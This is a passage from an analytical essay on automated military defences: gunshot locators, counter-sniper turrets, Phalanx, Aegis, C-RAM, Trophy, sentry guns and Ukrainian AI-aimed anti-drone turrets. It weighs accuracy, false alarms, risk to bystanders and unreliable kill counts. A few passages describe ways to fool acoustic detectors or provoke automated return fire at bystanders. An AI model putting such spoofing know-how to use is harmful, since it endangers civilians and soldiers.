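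Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when thousands of systems are in use. Miles reports in *New threat detection, countermeasure program introduced* that the Army had ordered about 8,000 Boomerangs and sent about half to war zones. If 4,000 vehicles each ran the system for ten hours a day, one false detection per thousand hours would mean 40 a day across the force. When the system only gives a spoken warning, each false detection briefly alarms a crew. No army would accept the same rate if each one set off a burst of machine-gun fire.

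RTX states that the vehicle version has an error of less than 2.5 degrees in bearing and 10 per cent in range. At 600 metres, those limits allow about 26 metres to either side and 60 metres nearer or farther, an area of roughly 6,000 square metres, which could hold a street of houses. The version that soldiers wear has limits of 7.5 degrees and 20 per cent, which give an area about six times as large at the same distance. This is accurate enough to show a soldier where to look, which is what the makers designed the system to do.

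### A live-fire study and a loudspeaker

The ShotSpotter study discloses much more about its methods. In December 2018, Pittsburgh police fired 324 live rounds into a bullet trap from nine positions, using three handguns at each. The system detected every incident, counting a quick burst as one, and placed 96.9 per cent of them within 25 metres of their true position. It missed three individual shots, all fired from the same playing field. When Calhoun and colleagues reanalysed the recordings using random subsets of at least six sensors, 96 per cent of shots were located within 15 metres.

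ShotSpotter's own employees tested the system, but they published the sensor data so that others can check the calculations. The test's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. Pittsburgh had an unusually dense sensor network, and the weather was cold with almost no wind. The police fired real guns, so the test measured how well the system detects and locates shots, but not how often it reports a shot when there was none. The results also do not carry over to a vehicle under fire. ShotSpotter had surveyed its sensors' positions over months, and police forces receive its alerts 10 to 15 seconds after a shot, which is quick enough to send a patrol car.

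Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini (2026), in *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization*, tested a cheaper network meant to catch poachers. In field tests, they played recorded gunshots through a loudspeaker and used four microphone units to locate it. The average error was 6.3 metres over an area of about 25,000 square metres and less than 15 metres over the largest area, which was about twice that size. They note that the recordings do not reproduce a bullet's shock wave or the way a real gun throws its sound forward, and they leave live-fire tests for later work.

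Errors in metres are not a fair way to rank the two systems, because ShotSpotter located real gunfire between houses, across much larger distances, while Wang and colleagues located a controlled sound source inside a small ring of sensors.

The newer paper gives more information about false alarms. In a separate test with audio streams, the software recognised 113 of 138 gunshots, or 82 per cent, and mistook 17 of 140 other sounds for gunshots, or 12 per cent. Gunshots made up about half of the test sounds, and the system's reports would be less reliable if gunshots were rarer. If only one loud bang in 20 were a gunshot, 1,000 bangs would produce about 41 correct reports and 115 false ones. About a quarter of the reports would then be right, which is acceptable when a ranger goes to check them.

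The paper also gives measurements of the twisted-mast problem from the previous section. The units stood on uneven ground, and their bearings were off by 3 to 9 degrees until the researchers calibrated each one with a sound from a known position. Afterwards the errors stayed below 2.5 degrees. One calibration at installation was enough because the units do not move. A vehicle on a rough road tilts continuously, so it has to measure its tilt instead of relying on a single calibration.

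Wang and colleagues were also evaluating a system they had built, though they were not selling a product. All the location results in this section come from groups with a stake in the system tested. The results may still be accurate, and several are quite believable, but there is little independent checking of the figures that would matter most for return fire, such as false alarms in a city during a battle.

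### CROSSHAIRS and its interceptor

In a notice to industry, DARPA (2003) asked for ideas for a program called CROSSHAIRS, whose main objective was "detecting, identifying and neutralizing a sniper threat" at an affordable price. The eventual design used Boomerang to detect gunshots and a radar called Cross-Cue to detect larger projectiles, such as rocket-propelled grenades, because earlier tests had shown that radar detects those best.

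The most relevant trial took place at the Redstone Technical Test Center in Alabama. Testers fired bullets and rocket-propelled grenades from different places, often at the same time. The vehicle under fire located the source of the shots and sent the position to a second vehicle, which automatically turned a weapon towards the shooter. Using this technique, called slew-to-cue, across two vehicles is more useful than an alarm because somebody else can return fire while the crew under attack protects itself.

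Karen Wood, who managed the program, told Miles that the system "kind of hit a home run" and met all its objectives for that phase. She was judging her own program, and Miles doesn't support her assessment with figures for the pointing error, the delay or the share of shots the system located. Miles also does not report that the second weapon fired. Passing a position between vehicles adds error too. The second vehicle needs precise positions for both vehicles and its own heading, and a range error that hardly affects where the first vehicle points can make the second vehicle's gun point off to the side.

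The last phase added protection against grenades. Wood wanted an interceptor that would not spray fragments, "because innocents could get killed". DARPA chose Iron Curtain, which fires straight down from the vehicle's roof at a projectile inches away to keep the warhead from going off. The system has well under a second to stop a grenade, which is too little time for the crew to intervene.

The Army later tried Iron Curtain on the Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle, and the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, independently reviewed the trials. They finished in March 2018 and included up to 50 live-fire events, about 70 per cent of them basic performance checks. Iron Curtain intercepted projectiles better than it had in tests in 2011 and 2014, but DOT&E concluded that it had not shown it could intercept threats or protect the vehicle and its crew well enough. Even successful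 interceptions regularly damaged the Stryker's armour, and the system had trouble in low light and simulated rain.

The Army dropped Iron Curtain that August. In Defense News' *Iron Curtain is out as possible active protection system for Stryker* (2018), the program manager, Colonel Glenn Dean, says that the system "generally worked in concept" but was not mature enough, and that fixing it would have taken too much time and money. The manufacturer, Artis (2019), described the same tests quite differently, reporting "a very high probability of kill" and quoting Dean's more favourable remarks. The accounts may differ partly over what counts as success, since a system can stop a warhead and still leave a hole in the armour. That can't fully explain the difference, because DOT&E also found the interception itself insufficient. Without DOT&E's independent review, the public record would make Iron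 Curtain look much better. In fiscal year 2019, the Army tested two other systems on the Stryker and, as DOT&E later reported, selected none of the three.

CROSSHAIRS led to a follow-on program for finding snipers before they shoot. DARPA's *C-Sniper* describes a planned prototype that would work from a moving vehicle and give its operator enough information to decide in time whether to engage. DARPA lists the program as complete and mentions no use in service. A shot is the best evidence of hostility, and an operator who engages before the sniper fires would have to decide without it.

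### Everything but the trigger

By the mid-2010s, machines could carry out every step of return fire except firing the weapon. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2015) describes Serenity, which combines microphones, heat sensors and cameras. It locates the source of incoming fire and turns a remotely controlled turret, usually armed with a 12.7 mm machine gun, towards it. A human operator then opens fire. Boomerang can also turn remote weapon stations towards the source of fire.

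None of the works cited here documents a fielded system that detects a shot and fires back at the shooter without a person deciding to fire. Such a system may still exist, since armies do not publish everything their turrets can do. Border sentry guns are a separate case because they detect intruders rather than gunfire.

People have long argued for the last step, letting the robot fire without waiting for a person to decide. In Singer's 2009 article, an officer remarked that a bullet could replace a robot's laser. The article gives two reasons an army might want this: the shooter may escape in the seconds a person spends deciding, and automatic return fire might deter attacks. Gordon Johnson of Joint Forces Command predicted that "anyone who would shoot at our forces would die", perhaps before the shooter could drop his weapon and run, and doubted that insurgents would accept such losses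 just to destroy machines.

Singer also cites Army research from 2004, which found that armed ground robots with a "quickdraw" response were much more effective than unarmed ones that had to call for fire from elsewhere. The quickdraw robots may have done better simply because they were armed, so the result doesn't show how much automatic firing adds. To measure that, we would need to compare them with armed robots whose operators have to approve each shot.

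The officer's argument is right about the motors but wrong about the information the machine needs. Pointing a laser at the wrong window does little harm, so a system can be good enough to mark a position but not nearly good enough to shoot at it.

At 600 metres, a person half a metre wide takes up about 0.05 degrees, one fiftieth of Boomerang's stated limit for bearing error. The microphones can therefore direct a camera to the right part of a street, but they can't pick out a person in it. Someone has to look at the picture, or software has to choose among the people in view. Making that choice with software is much harder than locating a gunshot, and the detection rates above don't measure it.

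### A location is not an identity

Calhoun and colleagues write, in a sentence about evidence in court, that acoustic location "cannot identify a shooter". It can give the place and time of a shot, but anyone might be at the window next to the right one. In a block of flats it may not even give the floor, since their height measurements were poor.

The shooter may also have left by the time the return shot lands. Suppose he fires from 600 metres away and immediately walks off at 1.5 metres a second. The sound of the blast takes 1.75 seconds to arrive, and the machine takes half a second to process it and another half second to turn the gun. The return shot takes 0.86 seconds to reach his firing position. It lands 3.6 seconds after he fired, when he is more than 5 metres away. If he fired from a window, two steps are enough to put a wall between him and the gun, and a relative who came to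 see what the noise was may be standing where he stood.

Police, allied soldiers, shopkeepers with rifles and guests celebrating at a wedding may also fire guns, and the sound of a shot does not reveal which side the shooter is on. RTX lets users set an exclusion zone that filters out friendly fire. This works as long as friendly troops stay in the zone, but in a real fight they move.

These uncertainties compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a report is genuine 95 per cent of the time, that the shooter is still there 80 per cent of the time, and that the system picks the right person 80 per cent of the time. The chance of hitting the attacker and not someone else is then at best 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 61 per cent. This just passes the more-likely-than-not test from the first section, under which one innocent life lost counts the same as one saved, but I doubt many commanders would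 want to defend the other 39 per cent of shots.

An enemy can deliberately increase the risk to bystanders. Defense Industry Daily describes an attacker who stands at a window behind the homeowner's child and fires a potshot to draw an automated response. He doesn't need to hit anything, because the return fire would kill the child, and he may gain more from that than from killing a soldier. Johnson's deterrence argument assumes that the return fire harms the person who provoked it, but here it would harm the child instead.

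The loudspeaker test suggests that a recording may be enough to give a false position to a network that works from the muzzle blast alone. A system that also requires a shock wave is harder to fool, but an attacker could fix a rifle in place and fire it remotely. These tricks can also fool a human operator, though he has a chance to notice the child or to wonder why a sniper would shoot from such an obvious spot.

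The "counterpunch" intuition is therefore a weaker justification than it seems. People accept hitting back because the attacker started the fight and made himself a fair target. The machine fires at a place, so this reason applies only as far as the machine can identify the person now there as the one who fired. Noah Shachtman's remark to Singer was also an impression of how people feel and was not based on a survey.

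### The value of the lost seconds

Defenders of automatic return fire reasonably argue that holding fire can also get people killed. Snipers survive by leaving quickly, and Scientific American's *The Fog of War* reported that insurgents in Iraq typically got away before American forces could respond. If soldiers always wait for certainty before firing back, the same sniper can shoot again the next day, and the deaths he causes among soldiers matter as much as a bystander's.

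Supporters can also point out that return fire can work without hitting anyone. Wood listed suppressive fire among her reasons for wanting the shooter's position. Suppressive fire is meant to make the shooter take cover and stop shooting, so a location that is wrong by 20 metres may be good enough. This answers the objection about accuracy but makes the one about bystanders worse, because suppression means putting many bullets into an area without picking out a person in it. That may be acceptable on an empty hillside, but in a street of houses I think it gives up most of what made the counterpunch attractive.

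In the example above, the automatic reply lands after 3.6 seconds. If a person takes 10 seconds to approve it, the invented figure from the previous section, it lands after 13.6 seconds. Both are too slow to prevent a second shot from a semi-automatic rifle, which can follow the first within a second. Saving ten seconds matters against a sniper who stays for several shots and then leaves, but even the automatic reply is too late against one who fires once and steps back from the window.

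Much of the possible gain comes before the decision to fire. Without a detector, soldiers may spend minutes looking for a sniper or never find him. A system like Serenity eliminates most of that search, points a gun at roughly the right place and shows the operator a picture of what is there. The case for automatic fire therefore depends only on the value of saving the last few seconds, which none of the tests described here measured. A useful trial would run the same turret with and without human approval, put bystanders and decoys in the scene, and count the snipers who escaped and the wrong people hit.

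## Service records: automatic defences on ships, vehicles and bases

Turrets that return fire at snipers still need a person to pull the trigger, but guns that intercept missiles, rockets and mortar bombs often fire by themselves. By the mid-2010s, at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could do this under human supervision. Combat has shown that such weapons can work, but their success rate is much harder to establish because most of the figures come from the forces that own them.

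### A ship gun that tracks its own rounds

The Phalanx combines a radar, a computer and a 20 mm Gatling gun in a single mount weighing about six tonnes. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target, then assess the kill, by itself. It does not depend on the ship's main combat system. Kunstmann writes that the Navy designed it to stand alone and deployed it before Aegis was fully operational. *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), a brochure from the manufacturer General Dynamics, reports that more than 850 systems have been built for 24 nations.

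The gun has to aim where the missile will be when the bullets arrive. Suppose the bullets average 1,000 metres a second and the missile flies at 300. If the gun fires when the missile is 1.3 kilometres away, the bullets and missile meet a second later, 1 kilometre from the gun. A slightly misaligned barrel or a gust of wind is enough to make the bullets miss.

The Phalanx tracks both the incoming missile and its own bullets on radar. Its computer measures how far the bullets are passing from the target and shifts the aim to close the gap, a method called closed-loop spotting. A human gunner does the same by eye when firing tracer rounds, which glow in flight. The radar measures the gap more precisely, and the computer can keep correcting the aim for as long as the gun fires, although each correction relies on bullets fired up to about a second earlier.

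Closed-loop spotting also removes most of the twisted-mast error described earlier. If the radar reads every bearing 1 degree too far left, it places both the missile and the bullets 1 degree too far left, so the measured gap between them is still right. The method does not prevent misidentification, and it would guide the bullets onto a friendly helicopter just as accurately.

The Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft, so its 1,550-round magazine lasts about 21 seconds. If each missile took a two-second burst, the gun could engage ten before the crew had to reload. A version introduced in 1999 added a camera system that lets it engage small boats, helicopters and drones. This made the gun more useful, but it also added slower targets that look more like civilian traffic and may have people aboard.

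*Close Call in the Red Sea*, an opinion article in Naval News, describes the automatic mode of the Phalanx gun. In this mode the gun searches for targets itself, gives priority to those heading for the ship and ignores those that have already passed it. The article concludes that an interception in this mode is hardly the commanding officer's choice. That is true of each burst of fire, although somebody still had to select the automatic mode.

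### What an Aegis crew decides in advance

Aegis directs missiles that reach much farther than the Phalanx's bullets, so crews have more time to decide, but a missile fired by mistake can hit an aircraft that was never near the ship. The system's four modes differ mainly in how much the crew decides before a target appears. The table follows Singer's list.

| Mode | What people settle beforehand | What they do during the engagement |
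|---|---|---|
| Semi-Automatic | That the system will advise them | Judge with the system when to shoot and at what |
| Automatic Special | Priorities, such as bombers before fighters | Watch, and override if necessary |
| Automatic | That the system may work without them | Receive the data, and override if necessary |
| Casualty | That keeping the ship from being hit comes first | Override if necessary |

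Aegis's Semi-Automatic mode requires human approval, and the other three modes in effect give humans a veto. Klare's (2018) review of Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* supports this reading for "auto-special" mode, in which he writes that Aegis can launch missiles by itself at whatever it has identified as hostile, while operators can abort the strike. Singer's list of modes is an outsider's summary rather than a Navy document, and it leaves the boundary between Automatic and Automatic Special rather vague.

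Setting priorities beforehand is a real but limited decision. An instruction to shoot bombers before fighters fixes the order of engagement, but it does not help the computer work out whether a particular echo is a bomber, a fighter or an airliner.

### USS *Gravely* and USS *Thomas Hudner*

The best-known recent use of the Phalanx was in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed movement that controls part of Yemen, were attacking ships. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced that the Houthis had fired one anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea late on 30 January 2024, and that the destroyer USS *Gravely* had shot it down without injuries or damage. CENTCOM did not name the weapon the ship used.

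That detail came from anonymous officials. Four of them told CNN that the missile came within a mile of the ship before the Phalanx destroyed it (*US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*). A senior defence official then confirmed to Navy Times that the Phalanx was the weapon used (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). The evidence that the Phalanx destroyed the missile is therefore good, though the Navy had not confirmed it on the record at the time.

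At 300 metres a second, a missile one nautical mile away is about 6 seconds from the ship. Under the assumptions in the calculations section, that is too little time even for a veto. The officials told CNN that destroyers had intercepted earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, which at the same speed leaves about 43 seconds, enough for human approval.

The last layer of defence was needed because the outer layers had not stopped the missile, and it worked. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told Navy Times that this was "not an optimal situation". He suggested the missile may have flown too low for the ship to detect it early, or the crew may have tried the ship's larger gun and missed. The senior official declined to explain. Neither CENTCOM's announcement nor the Navy Times report mentions whether a sailor approved the burst.

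Van Tol also cautioned that the Houthi weapons did not seem very advanced. They had mostly come one or two at a time, and he thought it was not yet clear how crews and systems would handle larger coordinated attacks. The case for fast weapons is strongest against such attacks, but the *Gravely* incident involved only one missile, so it provides no evidence about how the weapons would perform in them.

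Another destroyer, USS *Thomas Hudner*, provides a clearer example of how people and machines can divide the work. On the night of 15 June 2025, it was off the coast of Israel to help defend the country against Iranian missiles. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026), which relies on an unnamed Navy official, reports that several unidentified drones circled at 7,500 feet for some time before one dropped several thousand feet and accelerated towards the ship.

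The crew first manoeuvred the ship to find out what the drone intended. Once they judged it hostile, the combat system fired a short-range missile that hit it less than a mile away. A second drone was following close behind, too near for the ship's missiles, so the combat system switched to the 5-inch deck gun. Its third shot hit the drone a few hundred feet from the ship.

The manoeuvres gave the crew new evidence. When a ship turns, a drone that was heading towards it by chance will probably keep its course, whereas an attacker has to turn too. The crew had time for this test because drones are slow. At an assumed 50 metres a second, a drone 5 kilometres away needs 100 seconds to arrive, while a supersonic missile would need about 6. People used that time to decide whether the object was hostile, and the machine then chose the weapon. This is close to the arrangement suggested earlier for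 a missile detected at long range.

It is less clear whether a sailor approved the firing. According to the article, the combat management system "decided" to use the deck gun, which could mean that it fired by itself or that it recommended the gun and a sailor agreed. The article was written for general readers and relies on one anonymous official, so its wording is not enough to establish which happened.

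### Rockets, mortars and drones over Baghdad

The US military adapted the Phalanx for use on land as C-RAM, which shot down rockets and mortar bombs over bases in Iraq and Afghanistan. Avaz's *Američku ambasadu od udara spasilo moćno oružje*, a Bosnian news report that draws on CNN and an American group that campaigns for missile defence, dates C-RAM's first deployment in Iraq to 2004. It also repeats the group's figure that forces in the two countries used the system a thousand times. The figure is weak evidence because it comes second-hand from advocates of missile defence, and a thousand uses are not necessarily a thousand interceptions.

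The land version of the gun fires rounds that destroy themselves if they do not hit anything, because over a city, rounds that miss would otherwise fall on roofs and people instead of into the sea. Some risk remains because a round can fail to self-destruct. If one in 100 failed, a three-second burst of 225 rounds would drop about two live ones on the area below.

In an interview, Popular Science's *Robots at War*, Singer said that people turn the system on and off but can't react fast enough to decide what it shoots at. That is fair for a rocket or mortar fired from close by, but a mortar bomb from 4 kilometres away can stay in the air for about 40 seconds. Another reason to skip human approval is that hardly anything harmless looks like a mortar bomb on radar, so a person asked to approve each target would add little. People can do more good beforehand by keeping friendly helicopters out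 of the line of fire.

C-RAM now faces drones as well. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, attackers launched rockets and at least five drones at the US embassy in Baghdad. A witness quoted in Reuters' *Drones, rockets fired at US embassy in Baghdad, security sources say* saw at least three drones approach. C-RAM shot down two, and the third hit the embassy compound. These counts don't give a reliable success rate, because the witness may have missed some drones and the gun may never have had a clear shot at the one that got through.

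Shafaq News' *US Embassy activates C-RAM after drone detected over Baghdad Green Zone* (2026) reports a less successful case, in which the embassy activated the system against a drone of unknown origin but did not intercept it, according to a security source. The source also said that the embassy had used C-RAM almost daily in March. "Activated" could mean that the gun fired and missed or that it only tracked the drone. According to the report, the system had been idle for about 20 days, which shows that people switch it on for a particular threat.

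### Trophy and the soldiers beside the tank

Vehicles have even less time to respond than bases. Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael, uses radar panels around a tank's turret to detect an incoming rocket or missile. A launcher fires a burst of metal projectiles to destroy the warhead in flight, but only if a computer calculates that it will hit the tank. A grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in roughly 0.6 seconds, so the crew can decide whether to have the system switched on but cannot approve or veto individual shots.

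The Israeli army put Trophy on its Merkava tanks and reported a first combat interception near Gaza in 2011. The army and Rafael have reported many more since, but they are the main sources on how well Trophy works, and both have reasons to present it favourably.

Trophy's main danger is to friendly infantry, who often walk close to tanks, especially in towns, to protect them from attackers on foot. The metal projectiles and the fragments of the destroyed warhead can hit these soldiers. Iron Curtain's designers tried to limit this danger by making it fire straight down at very close range. Trophy stops the warhead farther out, which is better for the tank's armour but spreads the fragments over more ground.

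Rafael describes the risk to nearby soldiers as small. A fair comparison would also count the soldiers a grenade would have injured by exploding against an unprotected tank. Even so, Trophy shifts some of the danger from the crew to people outside, some of whom may be civilians who do not know the tank has it. Commanders can keep their own infantry at a distance, which makes it harder for the infantry to protect the tank, or switch Trophy off when people are close, which leaves the tank without its protection.

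### Why missiles are easier targets than people

The Phalanx, C-RAM and Trophy all fire at objects that move in ways few harmless objects do. An anti-ship missile, for example, flies low, fast and straight at the ship. Such distinctive movement matters a great deal when attacks are rare. In the earlier example with one hostile aircraft in 1,000, a "hostile" label was right only 9 per cent of the time. Suppose missiles are just as rare and all of them meet the gun's conditions for speed, height and direction, but only one harmless object in 10,000 does, rather than one in 100. An object that meets the conditions is then a missile about 91 per cent of the time.

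Short range also reduces the risk of accidents. An Aegis missile can hit an airliner cruising 10 kilometres up, but a gun that reaches about 2 kilometres cannot, even if its computer mistakes the airliner for a threat. A small defended area is also easier for people to keep clear, and they can switch off the automatic mode when friendly aircraft need to pass through it.

These conditions can fail even when the machine works properly. A friendly aircraft returning to a carrier flies towards the ships around it. A drone may fly as slowly as a light aircraft and circle for some time before turning towards a ship, as one did near *Thomas Hudner*, so its speed and direction reveal much less. People can also leave the switch in the wrong position. This is one reason why the accidents involving Phalanx, Aegis and the American air defence missile Patriot need separate study.

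Border sentry guns meet far fewer of these conditions, because their targets are people. South Korea developed the SGR-A1, a gun with cameras and heat sensors, for the heavily guarded strip along its border with North Korea, and Israel has placed remotely operated guns along the Gaza fence. A heat sensor can detect a person at night but cannot distinguish an attacker from a farmer, a defector or a soldier who wants to surrender. South Korea can argue that anyone in the strip is suspicious because nobody has permission to be there, but defectors also enter without permission.

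Published accounts disagree about whether the SGR-A1 can fire without a person's order. Its manufacturer, a Samsung company, has said that a person must give the order. According to Israeli accounts, operators of the Israeli gun watch its camera picture from a control room and decide whether to fire. There is therefore no clear record of either gun firing at people without a human decision.

Lack of time is also a much weaker argument for automatic fire here. Somebody walking at 1.5 metres a second needs 11 minutes to cover a kilometre, and a runner at 5 metres a second needs more than three. That gives an operator time to look at the picture, call out a warning and ask a superior. An army may still want automatic fire in case a crowd rushes the fence, the intruders start shooting or the radio link fails, but in most cases it would mainly save staff.

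John Tirpak, the editor of *Air Force Magazine*, told Singer that people will trust such machines once they "establish a track record of reliability in finding the right targets". His prediction was probably right. But a record against missiles is very weak evidence that a machine can find the right target among people, and anyone selling a sentry gun has a strong incentive to obscure the difference.

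### Hits without misses

Armed forces readily announce interceptions. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) credits USS *Spruance* with 16 kills on a single deployment. That shows an experienced crew and a working ship, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of drones and missiles that the ship fired at and missed.

Selective publicity can distort a weapon's service record. If a weapon stops 60 of 100 targets, but the public hears about all 60 successes and only 10 of the 40 failures, the success rate calculated from published reports would be 86 per cent instead of 60 per cent.

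In January 2025, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the US Navy's surface forces, gave figures for 15 months of fighting in the Red Sea. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) calls this a rare moment of transparency and reports 220 missiles and 160 five-inch shells "over the course of 380 separate engagements". Since 220 and 160 add up to 380, the ships would have fired only one missile or shell in each engagement if the report is right. That is hard to believe, because *Thomas Hudner* later needed three shells for one drone. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* describes the same total as nearly 400 munitions, so somebody probably mistook a count of munitions for a count of engagements. The total also evidently leaves out the Phalanx, which would fire 380 rounds in about five seconds.

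Even a count of shots and hits can mislead if we don't know how many missiles were fired at each target. Naval News reports that *Thomas Hudner* fired at least 23 long-range missiles in defence of Israel and made at least nine confirmed kills, a success rate of 39 per cent per missile. If the crew fired two at each target to be safe, however, they engaged only 11 or 12 targets and stopped at least three quarters of them. Both figures fit the same mission, and neither applies to a close-in gun.

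The two sides sometimes disagree about whether a ship was hit. In September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have struck two American destroyers, and CENTCOM denied it, according to Naval Today's *US denies Iranian claims of strikes on two navy destroyers* (2026). Smaller discrepancies are also common. When air defences fired over Baghdad that October, an Iraqi military statement mentioned one drone, but two security sources quoted in Reuters' *Drone intercepted near Baghdad’s Green Zone, military statement says* (2026) said the US embassy's defences had shot down two.

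CENTCOM (2026) reports that Iran attacked three destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz with missiles, drones and small boats and hit none of them. The claim is somewhat credible because a badly damaged destroyer is difficult to hide. But the result reflects the whole defence, including long-range missiles and jamming, and perhaps also poor Iranian aim, so it provides no separate figure for the automatic guns.

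These records include no comparison between a machine and human gunners who faced the same targets with the same warning. That comparison may not be needed for the last few seconds of an attack. A sailor aiming by hand at half past eleven at night would have had about six seconds to find and hit the missile heading for *Gravely*, and would very probably have failed. It would be more useful to compare an automatic gun with the same gun when a person approves targets at eight miles, but the Navy has not published the figures for that.

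## Battlefield reports: automated guns against drones, 2022 to 2026

Navies put automatic guns on ships because a single missile could sink one. Armies had less reason to put them beside every bridge and power station until cheap drones arrived in large numbers. In *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones?*, Kabachynskyi counted over 45,000 attack drones that Russia fired at Ukraine between February 2022 and May 2025. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*, Russia launched 63,000 in the first nine months of 2026, or about 230 a day.

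Missiles are a poor defence against drones in such numbers because of their cost. Military Times puts the price of an Iranian Shahed drone, a type Russia also uses, at about $35,000, and that of some interceptors at around $4 million. Jamming is cheaper, but it does not work on drones steered through an optical fibre. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret* describes physically hitting such drones as one of the few effective defences.

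Machine guns are cheap to fire, and armies already own thousands of them. But drones are hard to hit because they are small and fast, and they often attack at night. Armies have begun using computers to aim the guns.

### Aiming where the drone will be

A drone flying at 500 km/h covers 139 metres a second. If a turret needs a quarter of a second to take a picture, find the drone in it and turn the gun, the drone moves 35 metres in that time, about ten times the length of a Shahed. If the drone is crossing in front of the gun, a shot aimed at where the picture showed it will pass behind it.

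At an assumed average of 700 metres a second, bullets take 1.4 seconds to cover a kilometre, while the drone flies another 200 metres. Like the Phalanx, the turret has to aim where it predicts the drone will be, which the newsletter austereaero calls "fundamentally a prediction problem". A human gunner relies on experience, but misjudging the drone's speed by 5 per cent puts the bullets 10 metres off.

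A serviceman quoted in LB.ua's *Anti-aircraft machine gun battalion in Sumy Region receives batch of robotic turrets* (2026) says that Sky Sentinel, Ukraine's best-known turret, finds the aim point to within one metre in fractions of a second. In the example above, the turret could do this only if it measured the drone's speed to within half a per cent. That is plausible for a drone flying straight, because the turret has a laser rangefinder. But no computer can predict for certain what the drone will do after the gun fires. A gentle turn, at half the acceleration of gravity, moves the drone 5 metres from the predicted point in 1.4 seconds. The one metre is probably the error in the calculation, and the bullets may miss by more.

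A loose mount can also make the gun miss, even when the aim is calculated correctly. Sky Sentinel's engineers told Kabachynskyi that a millimetre of slack in the mechanism can move the shot by dozens of metres. This is right if the slack is close to the pivot. A millimetre of slack 5 centimetres from the pivot tilts the barrel by about 1 degree, which moves the shot about 20 metres at a range of one kilometre.

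A laser doesn't have to predict where a drone will be, because its light arrives almost instantly. Carmine Sky, a private company that runs turrets in Kyiv, put a 4-kilowatt laser called Blysk on duty there in November 2026. But the beam has to stay on a Shahed for several seconds to burn through its body, and cloud and fog weaken the beam. UA.News' *A laser designed to shoot down Russian Shahed drones* (2026) reports that Blysk had no confirmed hits by the time journalists visited.

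### What Ukraine has claimed for Sky Sentinel

Sky Sentinel is a heavy machine gun, usually the almost century-old M2 Browning, on a motorised mount with cameras. It costs about $150,000 and relies on radar for its first warning of a drone. By May 2025, according to Kabachynskyi, one prototype had shot down four Shahed drones.

On 5 October 2026, Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat made a bigger claim, saying on national television that these turrets had shot down jet-powered drones, "even Geran-5". Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine shoots down Russian jet drones with robotic turrets for first time* and Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* both quote him. The claim matters because jet drones outrun most of the interceptor drones that until recently brought down the majority of Russia's Shaheds.

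The statement is official and quite believable, but the quoted remarks include no number, date or place. They support the claim that turrets can hit jet drones, but not that they usually do. Ihnat also said that artificial intelligence "has eliminated human error", which may be true of aiming but not of misidentification.

He was more careful about range. Báo Mới's *Ukraine lần đầu dùng hệ thống súng máy kết hợp AI*, a Vietnamese report, quotes him as giving about one kilometre in favourable conditions only. A Carmine Sky representative gave two kilometres in good weather and 500 metres in fog, according to Інше ТВ's *Як бойові лазери і приватні ППО закривають небо України від ворога* (2026), a repost of a BBC News Ukraine report. These differences greatly affect how long a drone flying straight at the gun stays within range. The speeds in the table are illustrative round figures.

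| Target | Speed | Time from 2 km | Time from 1 km | Time from 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven Shahed | 200 km/h | 36 s | 18 s | 9 s |
| Jet drone | 500 km/h | 14 s | 7 s | 3.6 s |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 800 km/h | 9 s | 4.5 s | 2.3 s |

Range also determines how much ground a turret protects. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced 12 turrets in early October, and Carmine Sky counted 17 in Kyiv by November. If their coverage doesn't overlap, 17 turrets with a range of two kilometres cover about a quarter of the city's roughly 840 square kilometres, or about 6 per cent if the range is only one kilometre. Jet drones also tend to fly too high for a machine gun until they dive at a target. The developers' estimate that 10 to 30 turrets can protect a city is therefore plausible only if they mean protecting chosen sites, such as the bridges where several of Kyiv's turrets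 stand.

### Kill counts

Ukraine's Defence Ministry credits automated turrets with destroying more than 60 targets in its private air defence project, and dozens of drones over Kyiv in a single month, according to UA.News' *A private military company destroyed more than 60 aerial targets*. The first figure is doubtful because the ministry had given the same figure two weeks earlier for all the private teams together, as Vivdych (2026) noticed in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*. Either the turrets made all of those kills or someone reused the number carelessly.

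Carmine Sky says its turrets are 85 per cent effective. In the same statement, quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *C-UAS-as-a-service*, its spokesperson said that anything entering a turret's range "won't fly any further", which would mean 100 per cent. The 85 per cent could be a share of the drones that came within range, of those the guns fired at, or of something else. A drone that passed overhead at two kilometres might not count as a failure.

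Ukraine's air defence as a whole performs worse against jet drones than the company claims its guns do. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports official figures for 22 to 28 November 2026. Russia launched 1,126 jet drones that week, and the defenders destroyed 871, or 77 per cent. Aircraft, missiles and mobile gun crews contributed, and the figures do not show the turrets' share. That share is probably small, since the private project's total for most of a year is 60-odd targets. Military turrets add an unknown number.

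Much of the favourable publicity also comes from people who want to buy more turrets. UNITED24's *Sky Sentinel Fundraiser Completed* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform collected $3.3 million for 22 turrets. Kabachynskyi's article appeared in the month the appeal began, in UNITED24 Media, which shares the platform's name.

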